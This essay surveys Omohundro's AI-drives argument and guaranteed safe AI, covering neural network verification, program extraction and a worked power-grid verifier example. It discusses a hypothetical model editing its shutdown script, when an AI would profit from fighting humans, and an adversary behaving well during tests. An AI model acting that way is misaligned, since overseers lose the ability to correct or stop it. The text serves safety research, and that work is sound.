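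Trained networks look much more like Loosemore's alternative than like his logical machine, which supports this part of his argument. But many of the seven billion people he cites as examples protect themselves and accumulate resources.

His other argument is weaker. He reasoned that a machine intelligent enough to be unstoppable must know that its own reasoning can fail, so it would have to take its programmers seriously if they told it that putting everyone on a dopamine drip was a mistake. But knowing it may be wrong gives a machine a reason to check its facts, not to adopt somebody else's goal. The chess robot could accept that its designers meant something different and still ignore them, because ignoring them would win it more games.

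A learned goal can also be wrong in ways that nobody can see, whereas designers can at least reread a definition they wrote themselves. Loosemore recounts a dispute over a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, an AI measures human happiness with a network trained to recognise smiling faces. The training pictures include no microscopic drawings of smiles, so they don't determine whether the network will count such drawings as smiles, and the AI might fill the galaxy with them. Bill Hibbard objected that an AI able to do this could surely tell a drawing from a face. It probably could, but the network that measures its success might still give both the same score.

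### When fighting pays

Even an AI whose goals conflict with people's needs a reason to fight them. Shulman's comparison between cooperation and aggression can be written as an inequality. Let *C* be the value of cooperating, *S* the value of winning a conflict, *F* the value of losing it and *p* the probability of winning. Fighting pays only if:

*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *C*, which means *p* > (*C* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*)

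If winning is worth 100, losing 0 and cooperating 60, fighting is worthwhile for the AI only if its chance of victory is above 60%. Shulman suggested that people could credibly commit to making cooperation more attractive. Raising its value to 90 raises the threshold to 90%. He also suggested building systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. If an AI has no use for more than ten units of resources and cooperation provides them, it gains nothing more by winning a war.

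*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by Goldstein, is less hopeful. It applies a model of war as failed bargaining to AI with broadly human abilities. Goldstein expects two common causes of war to be especially likely in this case. First, the two sides may misjudge each other's strength, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. People would then not know *p* in the inequality, and opaque trained networks make this problem worse. Second, the sides may be unable to make promises that the other can rely on, so the AI could not count on *C*.

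### How to read a shutdown test

Experiments can test whether a particular trained model has anything like the drives, but their results are easy to misread. In a hypothetical test, a language model, which is a network trained on large amounts of text, works through a list of tasks on a computer. It finds a script that will switch it off before it finishes, and edits the script so that it doesn't run.

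Omohundro's explanation would be that the model expected to complete more tasks if it kept running. There are at least three others:

- The model took the instruction to finish the list as more important than the script.
- It imitated stories in its training data about computers that refuse to be switched off.
- Training had rewarded it for clearing away whatever stops a task, and it treated the script like any other obstacle.

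Experimenters can separate these explanations by changing the test, but not by only counting how often models edit the shutdown script. If adding one clear sentence that gives the shutdown priority ends the behaviour, the original instructions were probably ambiguous. If the model just as readily edits a script that blocks the task but switches nothing off, its own survival has little to do with the behaviour. Omohundro's explanation predicts that the model will resist more when many tasks remain and not at all when none do.

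Designers need to know which explanation applies because each requires a different fix, but the damage to anyone who relies on the script is the same in every case.

### A person can supply the goal

The case for hardening holds even if all the critics of the argument about drives are right. A language model takes instructions in ordinary language, so a person who wants to rob a bank can give it that goal directly.

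Omohundro expected people to make harmful systems by altering the utility function of a powerful design. With a trained model, they may only need to give it an instruction. If the developer has trained the model to refuse, someone with a copy of the weights can train it further until it complies.

Such a person can also get a good deal of skill from an AI agent. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It came second out of thirteen tools in a field that normally takes years of specialised work. Such an agent can also help a thief look for errors in a bank's software.

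Misuse is therefore at least as good a reason for hardening systems as the basic AI drives are. The argument from misuse assumes only that a capable tool exists and that someone has a motive to misuse it, so it doesn't depend on a theory about goals inside a network.

### Short code and many weights

Deep learning causes more trouble for proofs about the AI than for hardening. The program that runs a simple neural network fits on a page. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and replaces any negative total with zero, a step called ReLU (short for rectified linear unit). The next layer does the same to these totals with different weights.

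An engineer could prove that the program running a neural network multiplies and adds exactly as its specification requires. The proof would hold whether the network's weights steer a drone away from other aircraft or into them.

A useful proof therefore has to take the weights into account. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, show how this works with a tiny network for a drone. Its inputs are the distance *x* to an approaching aircraft and the angle *y* of its approach, and its output is a steering angle. Two neurons in the middle compute:

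*a* = ReLU(2*x* + 3*y*) and *b* = ReLU(*x* + *y*)

The output is *a* − *b*. The aim is to prove that it never exceeds 20 when *x* is between 4 and 6 and *y* is between 1 and 5. Interval arithmetic covers every value in those ranges by carrying the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

1. The sum 2*x* + 3*y* lies between 8 + 3 = 11 and 12 + 15 = 27.
2. The sum *x* + *y* lies between 5 and 11.
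3. Both sums are always positive, so ReLU changes neither.
4. The output *a* − *b* lies between 11 − 11 = 0 and 27 − 5 = 22.

The upper bound is above 20, so the proof fails even though the property is true. The output could reach 22 only if, at the same time, *a* were 27, which requires a distance of 6, and *b* were 5, which requires a distance of 4.

Wang and colleagues give two ways to repair the proof. One is to keep the formulas instead of only their ranges, so that the output simplifies to (2*x* + 3*y*) − (*x* + *y*) = *x* + 2*y*, which lies between 6 and 16. The other is to split the range of *y* at 3 and bound each half separately. This gives 2 to 16 for the lower half and 6 to 20 for the upper half, which is just tight enough for the proof.

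### Why the bounds loosen with depth

The problem also appears in an even simpler function, *f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*), with *x* between 0 and 1. The output is always 0, because the function subtracts a number from itself. Interval arithmetic records only that each term lies between 0 and 1, not that the two terms are equal, so it gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper bound of 1 − 0 = 1.

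Extra layers multiply this error. Suppose two neurons in the next layer each compute the same difference, plus a constant large enough to keep the whole range above zero. Their true values never change, but each has a computed range of width 2. Subtracting one from the other gives a width of 4, and doing the same in another layer gives 8. After ten such layers, the computed range is 1,024 wide, while the true output is still a single number.

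Real networks don't follow this pattern exactly, but their neurons also share inputs, and their layers combine ranges that interval arithmetic treats as independent. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) observes that the bounds on deep networks often become vacuous, meaning too wide to rule anything out.

Keeping the formulas solves the problem for *f*, but it stops being exact when the input to a ReLU may be either positive or negative. The output equals the input if the input is positive and zero if it is negative, so no single linear formula covers both cases. A verifier can approximate, which adds an error that later layers can enlarge, or it can treat the cases separately. Fifty such neurons can produce 2^50 combinations, or about 10^15. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) notes that the general problem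 is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

Good methods can still prove a lot about small networks. ReluVal, the program by Wang and colleagues, proved all 15 of the properties they tested. It settled one of them in less than four hours, after an earlier verifier had failed to resolve it in more than five days. On a network that reads handwritten digits, it proved for 39.4% of 5,000 test images that small changes to the image would not alter the network's answer.

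### How large and how interesting

The annual competition that vibecheck entered shows which networks researchers now try to verify. In 2026 it set 3,618 problems on 553 networks. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool can score by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. These four sets of problems show the range:

| Network | Weights and other parameters | Property to prove |
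|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The controller keeps a simulated drone stable |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice stays within set limits over a range of situations |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | An image keeps its label if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | An image keeps its label when selected pixels, from one to all of them, change slightly |

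The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, with 18 problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same maximum network size for 2025. The competition includes problems that people have proposed, whether or not a tool has solved them.

The transformers are the most relevant comparison because today's language models are also transformers. Those in the competition have only two or three layers, and the team that proposed them kept them small because transformers are so hard to verify. These small models label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Developers seldom publish the size of their best models, but GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 1,270 times as many as VGG-16 and more than two million times as many as the competition's transformers.

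Faster verifiers might narrow the gap in size, but they would not supply the missing properties. A proof about VGG-16 covers small changes to one picture and gives no assurance about any other picture. Nobody can define deception or manipulation as a limit on pixel values. The drone's stability is the property in the table closest to conduct, because it concerns the controller's actions over time. But that property is for the smallest network in the table, and the simulated drone is itself a small neural network trained to approximate a real one.

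Some teams accept a weaker result so that they can handle larger networks. One tool in the 2026 competition includes a statistical method that scales better but gives only a probability that the property holds. An attacker could still search for and find a rare input on which the network fails.

Even a valid proof may not apply to the network that people run. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10^16 + 1 - 10^16 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction is done first. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that common methods of bounding a network's output are not sound in practice, even for a plain sum, because they calculate their bounds for only one order of operations. Overflow had similarly broken Bentley's binary search.

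### Checking the output, or having the network write a program

Engineers can also apply proof outside the network, most simply by checking each output. Checking that one steering angle doesn't exceed 20 takes a single comparison, however large the network is, whereas proving that the drone's angle never exceeds 20 took careful work even for a network with two neurons in the middle. The verifier in guaranteed safe AI can work this way.

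The designers still need a safe action for the drone to take when an output fails the check. They also need a rule that a computer can test on one output at a time, such as a steering limit. "Do not give harmful advice" can't be tested this way, because advice can look sensible and still do harm once someone follows it.

In an approach called vericoding, the network can also write an ordinary program and a machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification. Once the proof passes the checker, people can run the program without the network. This suits tasks such as sorting a list or checking a password, but it is much less useful for recognising a smile, because nobody knows how to write that specification.

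A model wrote Vibecheck, a neural network verifier, and the competition judged it by its answers, giving 10 points for a correct one and deducting 150 for a wrong one. Its score is good evidence that its code is sound on problems of that kind, but it is not a proof. A proof is essential because a mistake in the verifier could certify an unsafe network. For the same reason, Tegmark and Omohundro's rule against letting an AI write the proof checker makes equal sense for a neural network verifier.

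### Recovering the algorithm

A third approach is to find out what the network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a set of numbers, the hidden state, as a memory. Their method is called MIPS. For the task of adding two binary numbers it works like this:

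1. MIPS trains networks of different sizes and looks for the smallest that answers every test example correctly.
2. It simplifies the weights without reducing the network's accuracy.
3. It sorts the hidden states into groups. For addition, 10,000 hidden states form four tight clusters. Two bits are enough to label four clusters, and they turn out to be the digit to write down and the digit to carry.
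4. It searches for short formulas that reproduce how the bits change at each step, and writes them out as a Python program.

The resulting program uses the method children learn at school. At each position it adds the two digits and the carry, writes 1 if the total is odd, and carries 1 if the total is at least two. Michaud and colleagues then proved in Dafny that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including those not in the test data, but they had to do this last step by hand.

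MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 of the 62 when it had to work out the rule from examples. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, so together they solved 43.

The success rate of about half applies only to tasks that a network had learned to do with 100% accuracy, because Michaud and colleagues dropped the rest. The tasks were very simple, such as adding the last few numbers in a list. MIPS succeeded with binary addition but failed at addition in bases 3 to 7, and it couldn't recover a program that finds the largest number seen so far. Some failures came from noise in the hidden state, which put a few wrong entries in the table from which MIPS infers a program. In other cases, the network had stored information as a continuous quantity, while MIPS looks for bits and whole numbers.

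Code is not always easier to understand than weights. Without the simplification in step 2, the program for adding the last five numbers was a hard-to-follow mix of five variables and unexplained constants such as 198 and 483. The simplified program stored the last five numbers and added them up. A proof checker could handle either version, but a person could learn something only from the simplified one.

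Michaud and colleagues named transformers and much larger networks as the next steps. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), which cites their work, examines attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input. Explaining one mechanism is a smaller task than replacing a whole network, since a replacement has to do everything useful that the network does. Even if researchers extracted a complete program for recognising smiles, they would still need a specification to prove it correct.

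## How the proposals reached the research agendas of the 2020s

Michaud and colleagues' method for turning a network into a program was one piece of a larger plan that Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and one of their co-authors, had published with Omohundro in September 2023. The following May, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) introduced the framework of that name. Tegmark and Omohundro were among the paper's 17 authors.

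The framework's similarity to Omohundro's earlier proposals is not by itself evidence that they influenced it. Computer scientists were proving programs correct long before he made those proposals, and people who work on the same problem with the same tools often reach similar answers. Evidence of influence includes a citation, a shared author, or an author's own account of where an idea came from. A citation is evidence only for the idea it supports, so someone who cites Omohundro on why an AI might resist shutdown may not have taken any ideas about proofs from him.

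Proof-carrying code shows why the test has to be strict. At Stanford in 2007, Omohundro asked for software like this, which comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro made it the central component of their 2023 plan, but they credit it to George Necula, who proposed it in a 1998 thesis. A researcher who used the idea in the 2020s could have taken it from Omohundro, Necula or a textbook.

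### The research priorities of 2015

Tegmark had written about AI safety and proof long before he worked with Omohundro. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, drew up a list of useful research that became the basis of an open letter with nearly 7,000 signatures. They sorted the technical work under four headings:

- **Verification:** did I build the system right?
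- **Validity:** did I build the right system?
- **Security:** how can I stop unauthorised people from manipulating it?
- **Control:** if I built it wrong, can I still fix it?

A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the difference between verification and validity. Suppose its formal requirement is to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container. It will do best by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up. An engineer could prove that the robot meets its requirement, so verification would succeed, but the requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

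Russell and colleagues cite Omohundro three times, always his 2007 Singularity Summit talk and always in discussing long-term control. They cite it for the claims that capable systems may be hard to control, may avoid being switched off and may gather resources. By the test, this is good evidence that the argument about drives had reached a mainstream research agenda.

The sections on verification and security don't cite Omohundro, though his remedies belong there. They recommend building AI on verified software, and their examples of such software are seL4, an operating system kernel that its developers proved correct against a formal specification, and a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. They also suggest that cryptography favours defenders over attackers. Omohundro had argued for both points by 2014, but the authors could easily have reached them without him.

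A longer companion document from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, follows the same pattern. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* proposes, among many other things, trying to prove that the software confining an AI will behave as intended. It cites Omohundro's 2007 talk and 2008 paper on the drives, but none of his later work on provable limits.

Russell and colleagues also describe a difficulty for any plan in which one AI certifies the next, as S1 might certify S2 in Omohundro's scaffold. Suppose a machine will accept a successor only after proving that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If both reason with the same formal system, the machine must prove that its own system is trustworthy. Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent system strong enough to be useful. The scaffold partly avoids the problem because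 people decide which axioms to trust and whether to build S2. The problem would return if the machines built later stages on their own.

### Dalrymple's debt to Drexler

David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, set out a plan in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, written under the name davidad. According to a summary quoted in *Gaia Network*, a later proposal that builds on his, people would use systems just short of AGI to build a detailed simulation of the world. They would then train an AI inside the simulation and formally verify there that the AI respects people's broad preferences and avoids catastrophe.

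This looks like the scaffold, since weaker AI helps to make stronger AI safe, but Dalrymple has credited Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler (2023) argued that society should give important tasks to "open agencies", in which separate systems and people fill separate roles, instead of to one opaque agent. To develop a drug, for example, one system could propose compounds, others could test and report on them, people could choose between the options, and an auditor that had no part in the planning could check the work.

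Drexler presented the open agency as an alternative to the long-established picture of a single superintelligent agent pursuing a narrow goal, such as Omohundro's chess robot. The robot plans, acts and judges its own success, so nothing inside it independently checks a plan before the robot carries it out. An open agency adds that check, but the check depends on the checker being independent, and two systems with the same training might share blind spots.

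Drexler had formulated the model in 2022, though his post appeared two months after Dalrymple's. The two had been colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The *Open Agency Architecture* page on the discussion forum LessWrong credits the proposal to both of them, among others. In the 2024 paper, Dalrymple thanks Drexler for having already separated the jobs of specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution.

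In March 2024, David "davidad" Dalrymple added a note to his post saying that his thesis for the UK's Safeguarded AI programme had largely replaced it. Dalrymple still considered the programme an open agency architecture, so his own words document Drexler's influence on it.

### The 2023 argument for proof

Tegmark and Omohundro trace their joint approach to Tegmark's 2018 talk *Intelligible Intelligence*, a talk by Omohundro in May 2023, and Omohundro's *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, which contains the plan for provable limits and the scaffold. This citation is the clearest evidence that those proposals reached the research agendas of the 2020s, although Omohundro himself introduced them.

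They claim that mathematical proof is the only path to AGI that people can be certain of controlling. The abstract argument has four steps:

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms.
2. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
3. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it.
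4. People therefore need technology for which a proof of safety exists.

The second step is right in principle for an exact model of the machine, because checking every state would prove any safety property that holds. But Omohundro estimates that even 500 bits of memory have far more possible states than a computer using the whole visible universe could check one by one. Many properties have much shorter proofs, but there is no guarantee that anyone can find one, so a system might be safe even if nobody ever proves it.

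A system can also be secure in practice when no proof can guarantee it. A lock with a 1,000-bit key has a flaw in the strict sense, because a thief might guess the key. No sound proof can establish that a thief will never open it, but the chance of a correct guess is negligible. Cryptographers usually prove a weaker claim, such as that breaking a code is at least as hard as solving a problem they believe to be intractable. Tegmark and Omohundro hold up cryptography as the example to follow, but this kind of proof leaves a successful attack possible, though impractical.

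Their other argument, which doesn't depend on Gödel, is that people without a proof must rely on evidence such as test results. A capable adversary can fake that evidence or behave well during the tests, but it can't fool a sound proof checker. This is a good reason to prefer proof where one is available, but it doesn't show that one will be available for the properties people care about most. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that work can start with properties that are easy to state, such as keeping out anyone without valid credentials.

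The paper never cites *The Basic AI Drives*, and by then the case for proof no longer depended on the drives. The adversary in the paper is often a person with a capable tool, and one of its examples is a Meta language model whose weights leaked within a week of the company giving academics access. Omohundro had not dropped the older argument, however. *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023), a Future of Life Institute podcast of about two hours on the paper, includes a six-minute segment on the drives.

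In December 2023, *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023) proposed a rule that was easier to satisfy. Tegmark first defined provable safety as making harm physically impossible. He then suggested that the law should forbid AGI that lacks at least quantitative safety bounds, just as it forbids selling a drug without figures for how many patients will suffer side effects. Such a bound could allow a small, known probability of harm.

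### What had changed since 2014

Omohundro's scaffold needed an AI that could find proofs, and in 2014 he had no working example to cite. By 2023 there were some. OpenAI's GPT-f had proved 56.5% of a set of Metamath theorems in 2020, and a system from Meta reached 82.6% two years later. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore predicted that AI would soon prove programs correct faster and better than people could, though people would still write the specification, with AI assistance. The prediction has held up fairly well so far. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that vericoding succeeded on 82% of problems in Dafny, but on only 27% in Lean, another proof language.

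The second new element was their answer to deep learning. They accepted that large networks are too messy to verify and proposed, "controversially" in their word, that powerful deployed systems should generally not be neural networks. Networks are good at learning because a calculation shows which small change to the weights will reduce the error, a guide that is missing when searching through all possible Python programs. But once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as well.

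One way to get that code is to ask the AI to write down what it knows, as a physicist writes down a law of motion. Tegmark and Omohundro worried that only an AGI-level AI might be able to do this, and that by then it could be too late. The alternative is to have a second AI study the first one's weights and extract the algorithm. Michaud and colleagues automated this approach for small networks.

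The plan requires somebody to train the network before anyone can extract code from it, and the network has no proof of safety during training. If powerful chips ran only proven code, as Tegmark and Omohundro want, nobody could train the network on them. The obvious fix is to prove limits on the program around the network, like the loop around Omohundro's chess program, and leave the network unproven.

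Secure hardware would enforce the rules through "provable contracts", which check that an action meets a formal specification before a device carries it out. These contracts generalise the smart contracts on Omohundro's 2014 list. In one scenario, terrorists use AGI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and spread it by drone. They would have to get past separate checks in the design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones. The two also describe a chip that needs a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep working, an idea they credit to the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Whoever issues the tokens can stop the AI by withholding them.

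### Who made guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and Joar Skalse led the drafting of the 2024 paper. The six core authors were Omohundro, Tegmark, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Sanjit Seshia and Christian Szegedy, and nine other people contributed.

According to the paper's acknowledgements, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple discovered how similar their agendas were at the AI safety summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and this was "a key causal factor in this paper's creation". Omohundro is not part of that account, but he already knew two of the four. He had just written a paper with Tegmark, in which he thanked Dalrymple for helpful discussions.

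Dalrymple and colleagues present the framework as a convergence of existing approaches and claim no novelty for its three-part structure of world model, safety specification and verifier. They trace that structure back to a problem-solving program from 1961. They also name seven works as central examples. Besides the 2023 paper and Dalrymple's own programme thesis, these are:

- *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in which Szegedy wrote about autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language.
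- *Trustworthy AI* (2021), by Jeannette Wing.
- *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Seshia and two colleagues, who had released a first version in 2016.
- *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Russell.
- A February 2024 essay by Bengio about a "cautious scientist AI" with safety bounds that converge.

Seshia is the strongest candidate for the main influence on the verification side. The bibliography lists 17 works that he wrote or co-wrote, including one on analysing and redesigning a neural network that steers an aircraft on the ground. Authors tend to cite themselves, so the number exaggerates his influence, but the cited work is much closer to existing engineering than anything Omohundro had published. Bengio's contribution appears in the definition of guaranteed safe AI, which accepts an estimated bound on the probability of harm that becomes more accurate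 with more computation. Tegmark and Omohundro had already cited Szegedy's work in 2023. The only evidence for Wing's influence is one article and a place among the contributing authors.

The bibliography lists Omohundro once, for the 2023 paper, and omits both *The Basic AI Drives* and the 2014 article. He is also missing from the paper's list of people who warned about advanced AI, which runs from Samuel Butler in 1863 through Alan Turing and Bostrom in 2002 to recent figures such as Geoffrey Hinton. As a core author, he could presumably have asked for a mention. The omission makes more sense given the paper's summary of the danger, which rests on the difficulty of specifying goals, the advantage of greater intelligence in a conflict and the chance that a system fails to adopt the goal it was given. None of these requires the claim that almost any goal leads to self-protection.

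Omohundro's remedies had more influence than his warning. Dalrymple and colleagues list partial successes that would be worthwhile even if the full framework fails, including "provably compliant" cybersecurity, geofencing, remote kill switches and verified sensors. All four closely match proposals in the 2023 paper. The link is documented in this case, because Dalrymple and colleagues cite that paper and its two authors were on their team.

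The idea of extracting code from a network fared worse. Dalrymple and colleagues use the 2023 paper as one of their central examples, but they treat extraction as a possible alternative to guaranteed safe AI because it doesn't use a separate model of the world. They expect such a model to be easier to understand in many cases than a capable AI's behaviour, and they give the example of chess, where the rules are far simpler than a strategy for playing well.

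## Guaranteed safe AI: world model, safety specification and verifier

Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) keeps the description of the world separate from the AI that acts in it. People can then check what a system would do to the world without understanding how it decides.

Dalrymple and colleagues define a GS AI system as one equipped with a quantitative safety guarantee, which comes from three components:

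- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its environment;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The definition adds a condition for each component. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should overestimate the danger where it cannot be exact. The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee, which can be a proof that nothing can go wrong, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computation.

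### A village power grid

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI manages the electricity supply of a village with a clinic. The engineers' world model has four parts:

- The battery holds 50 kilowatt-hours (kWh).
- The village uses 10 kWh an hour. Its solar panels supply 10 kWh in a clear hour and nothing in a cloudy one, and each hour has an independent 10% chance of cloud.
- Residents may charge an electric car, which takes another 10 kWh an hour.
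- A diesel generator supplies 20 kWh an hour when it is on.

Under the specification, the probability of a blackout before the current plan ends must be at most 1%, whatever the residents do. The residents can debate the 1% limit without knowing anything about AI.

To save fuel, the AI proposes leaving the generator off for the next four hours. The verifier works through the proposal:

1. The worst the residents can do is charge the car in every hour, which takes 40 kWh and leaves 10.
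2. One cloudy hour uses the remaining 10 kWh, so a second causes a blackout.
3. The chance of at least two cloudy hours in four is 1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 5.2%.
4. This is above 1%, so the plan fails.

A gatekeeper, which lets an output take effect only after verification, stops the command from reaching the generator. The AI then proposes a three-hour plan. Charging the car now takes 30 kWh and leaves 20 kWh, so a blackout would happen only if all three hours were cloudy, which has a probability of 0.1%. The gatekeeper lets this plan through.

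### The definition in symbols

An appendix to the 2024 paper states the definition formally. It starts with a set of actions *A*, a set of world states *S* and a set of observations *O*. In the village, these are the generator settings, the possible conditions of the battery and the weather, and the meter readings. The rest builds on them:

- A policy is a function π: (*O* × *A*)\* × *O* → Δ(*A*). It takes the history of observations and actions, ending with the latest observation, and returns a probability for each possible next action. The star means "any number of times", and Δ(*A*) is the set of all probability distributions over *A*. The set of all policies is Π.
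- A world model is a function *m*: *S* × *A* → P(Δ(*O* × *S*)). It takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. P stands for the collection of all subsets, and *M* is the set of all world models.
- A specification is a function ψ: Π × *M* → [0, 1], which gives each policy and world model a number from 0 to 1. In the village, it is the highest blackout probability that the residents' behaviour could produce.
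- A verifier is an algorithm V: Π × *M* → P([0, 1]), which computes or estimates that number and returns a set of values, such as a range.

A GS AI system consists of π, *m*, ψ and V, where V(π, *m*) must lie within a permissible set. For the village, that set is the range from 0 to 0.01.

When the generator is off, the village's world model returns one of two distributions. If nobody charges the car, the battery keeps its charge with probability 0.9 and loses 10 kWh with probability 0.1. If somebody does, the battery loses 10 kWh with probability 0.9 and 20 kWh with probability 0.1.

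A real grid has far too many states for this kind of hand calculation, so it helps that a verifier can return a range. After a minute it might have established only that the blackout probability lies between 0 and 6%, which is not enough for approval. An hour later it might have narrowed this to between 0 and 0.8%, which is. (The formula in the appendix has the ranges growing with time, apparently by mistake.)

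### Clouds and neighbours

In the village model, the engineers treat the weather as Bayesian uncertainty, giving clouds a probability that they can revise as records accumulate. They treat the car as Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight. They list what the residents might do but assign no probabilities, so the verifier must check the plan against every item on the list.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in this second way. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand, and point out that such a model would itself be an AGI. A list of possible behaviours is much easier to write and read.

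The choice can change whether a plan passes. If the engineers had assumed that residents charge the car in half of all hours, at random, the four-hour plan would have a blackout probability of about 0.4% and would pass. But on the evening before a holiday, when residents charge the car for all four hours, the probability of a blackout is 5.2%.

Engineers can also combine the two kinds of uncertainty in a credal set, a set of probability distributions. If they are unsure about the weather, they might put the chance of cloud anywhere from 5% to 20%. The verifier then has to use 20%, and the three-hour plan still passes, with a blackout probability of 0.8%.

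A longer list of behaviours strengthens the guarantee but makes the verifier reject more plans. If the village might have a second car, the three-hour plan fails even in perfect weather. If a resident might cut the main cable, every plan fails. Somebody therefore has to decide which behaviours to leave out, and the guarantee doesn't cover those.

### When a plan fails, or the model does

The right response to a rejection depends on the system. One of the paper's examples is an AI that screens requests to synthesise DNA and accepts a sequence only if its risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound. If a request fails, the machine doesn't make the DNA. The specification also requires it to accept beneficial sequences, so a machine that refuses everything would not meet it. By contrast, a village can't make its electricity supply safe by switching it off.

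The village therefore needs a backup controller, which can be as simple as a switch that turns on the generator. The generator's 20 kWh an hour covers ordinary use and the car even when it is cloudy, so the backup works even if the battery is empty. Engineers can prove this in one line, whereas the AI's fuel-saving plans may be very complicated.

Approval also expires after three hours, and the backup takes over unless the AI has a new plan approved by then. A short horizon makes verification easier because it leaves fewer possible futures to check. It doesn't reduce the risk over a whole year, since the risks of successive plans add up.

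A runtime monitor meanwhile compares events with the world model. If the battery loses 30 kWh in an hour, perhaps because somebody has bought a second car, the monitor hands control to the backup, even if the approved plan has time left, because the model rules out such a loss. The model allows three cloudy hours in a row, but considers them so unlikely that, if they occur, its weather assumptions may be wrong. The engineers must decide in advance how unlikely an event has to be to count as a sign that the model is wrong.

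A second car would also invalidate the proof about the backup, since demand could now reach 30 kWh in a cloudy hour. The proof for a backup should therefore rest on fewer assumptions about the world than the proof for the main system, and it should guarantee less. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that meets its full specification in the conditions its designers planned for and a smaller core specification outside them, possibly with several levels of backup. In the village, the core specification could be to keep the clinic supplied, and the backup could meet it by disconnecting everybody else when demand is too high.

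This improves on Omohundro's fallback of shutting down, which an attacker could trigger by faking a sensor reading. In the village, a faked reading would waste diesel and might cut off some homes, but the clinic would keep its power.

### Three scales

Dalrymple and colleagues rank methods for building each component by how much safety each method would provide if it worked, so a high level does not indicate that a method is practical. The table shows some of the levels.

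| Component | Lowest level | Some levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: no model, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 1: a trained black-box simulator; 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets; 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
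| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 2: a standard set of tests; 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

The village's world model is at level 3 if experts have audited it. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a faithful simplification of the laws of physics. Even a perfect model of physics would be incomplete, since whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on facts about human cells.

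The top and bottom levels both lack a world model. At level 5, the top level, the specification has to hold in every possible world. This is feasible for a program that sorts a list but not for preventing blackouts, because in some possible world the cable breaks. A single system can mix levels, with strong models of its own equipment and weaker ones of the people around it.

The village's specification is also at level 3. A rule against harmful advice is much harder to write. Designers could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to tell what it believes. A level 4 specification is a compromise that uses logic at the top and neural networks to recognise concepts such as "person" in the data.

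The behaviour of a whole system is sometimes easier to specify than that of its parts. For example, nobody can write down exactly which images show a pedestrian, but engineers can define a collision in terms of positions and require a car to avoid one.

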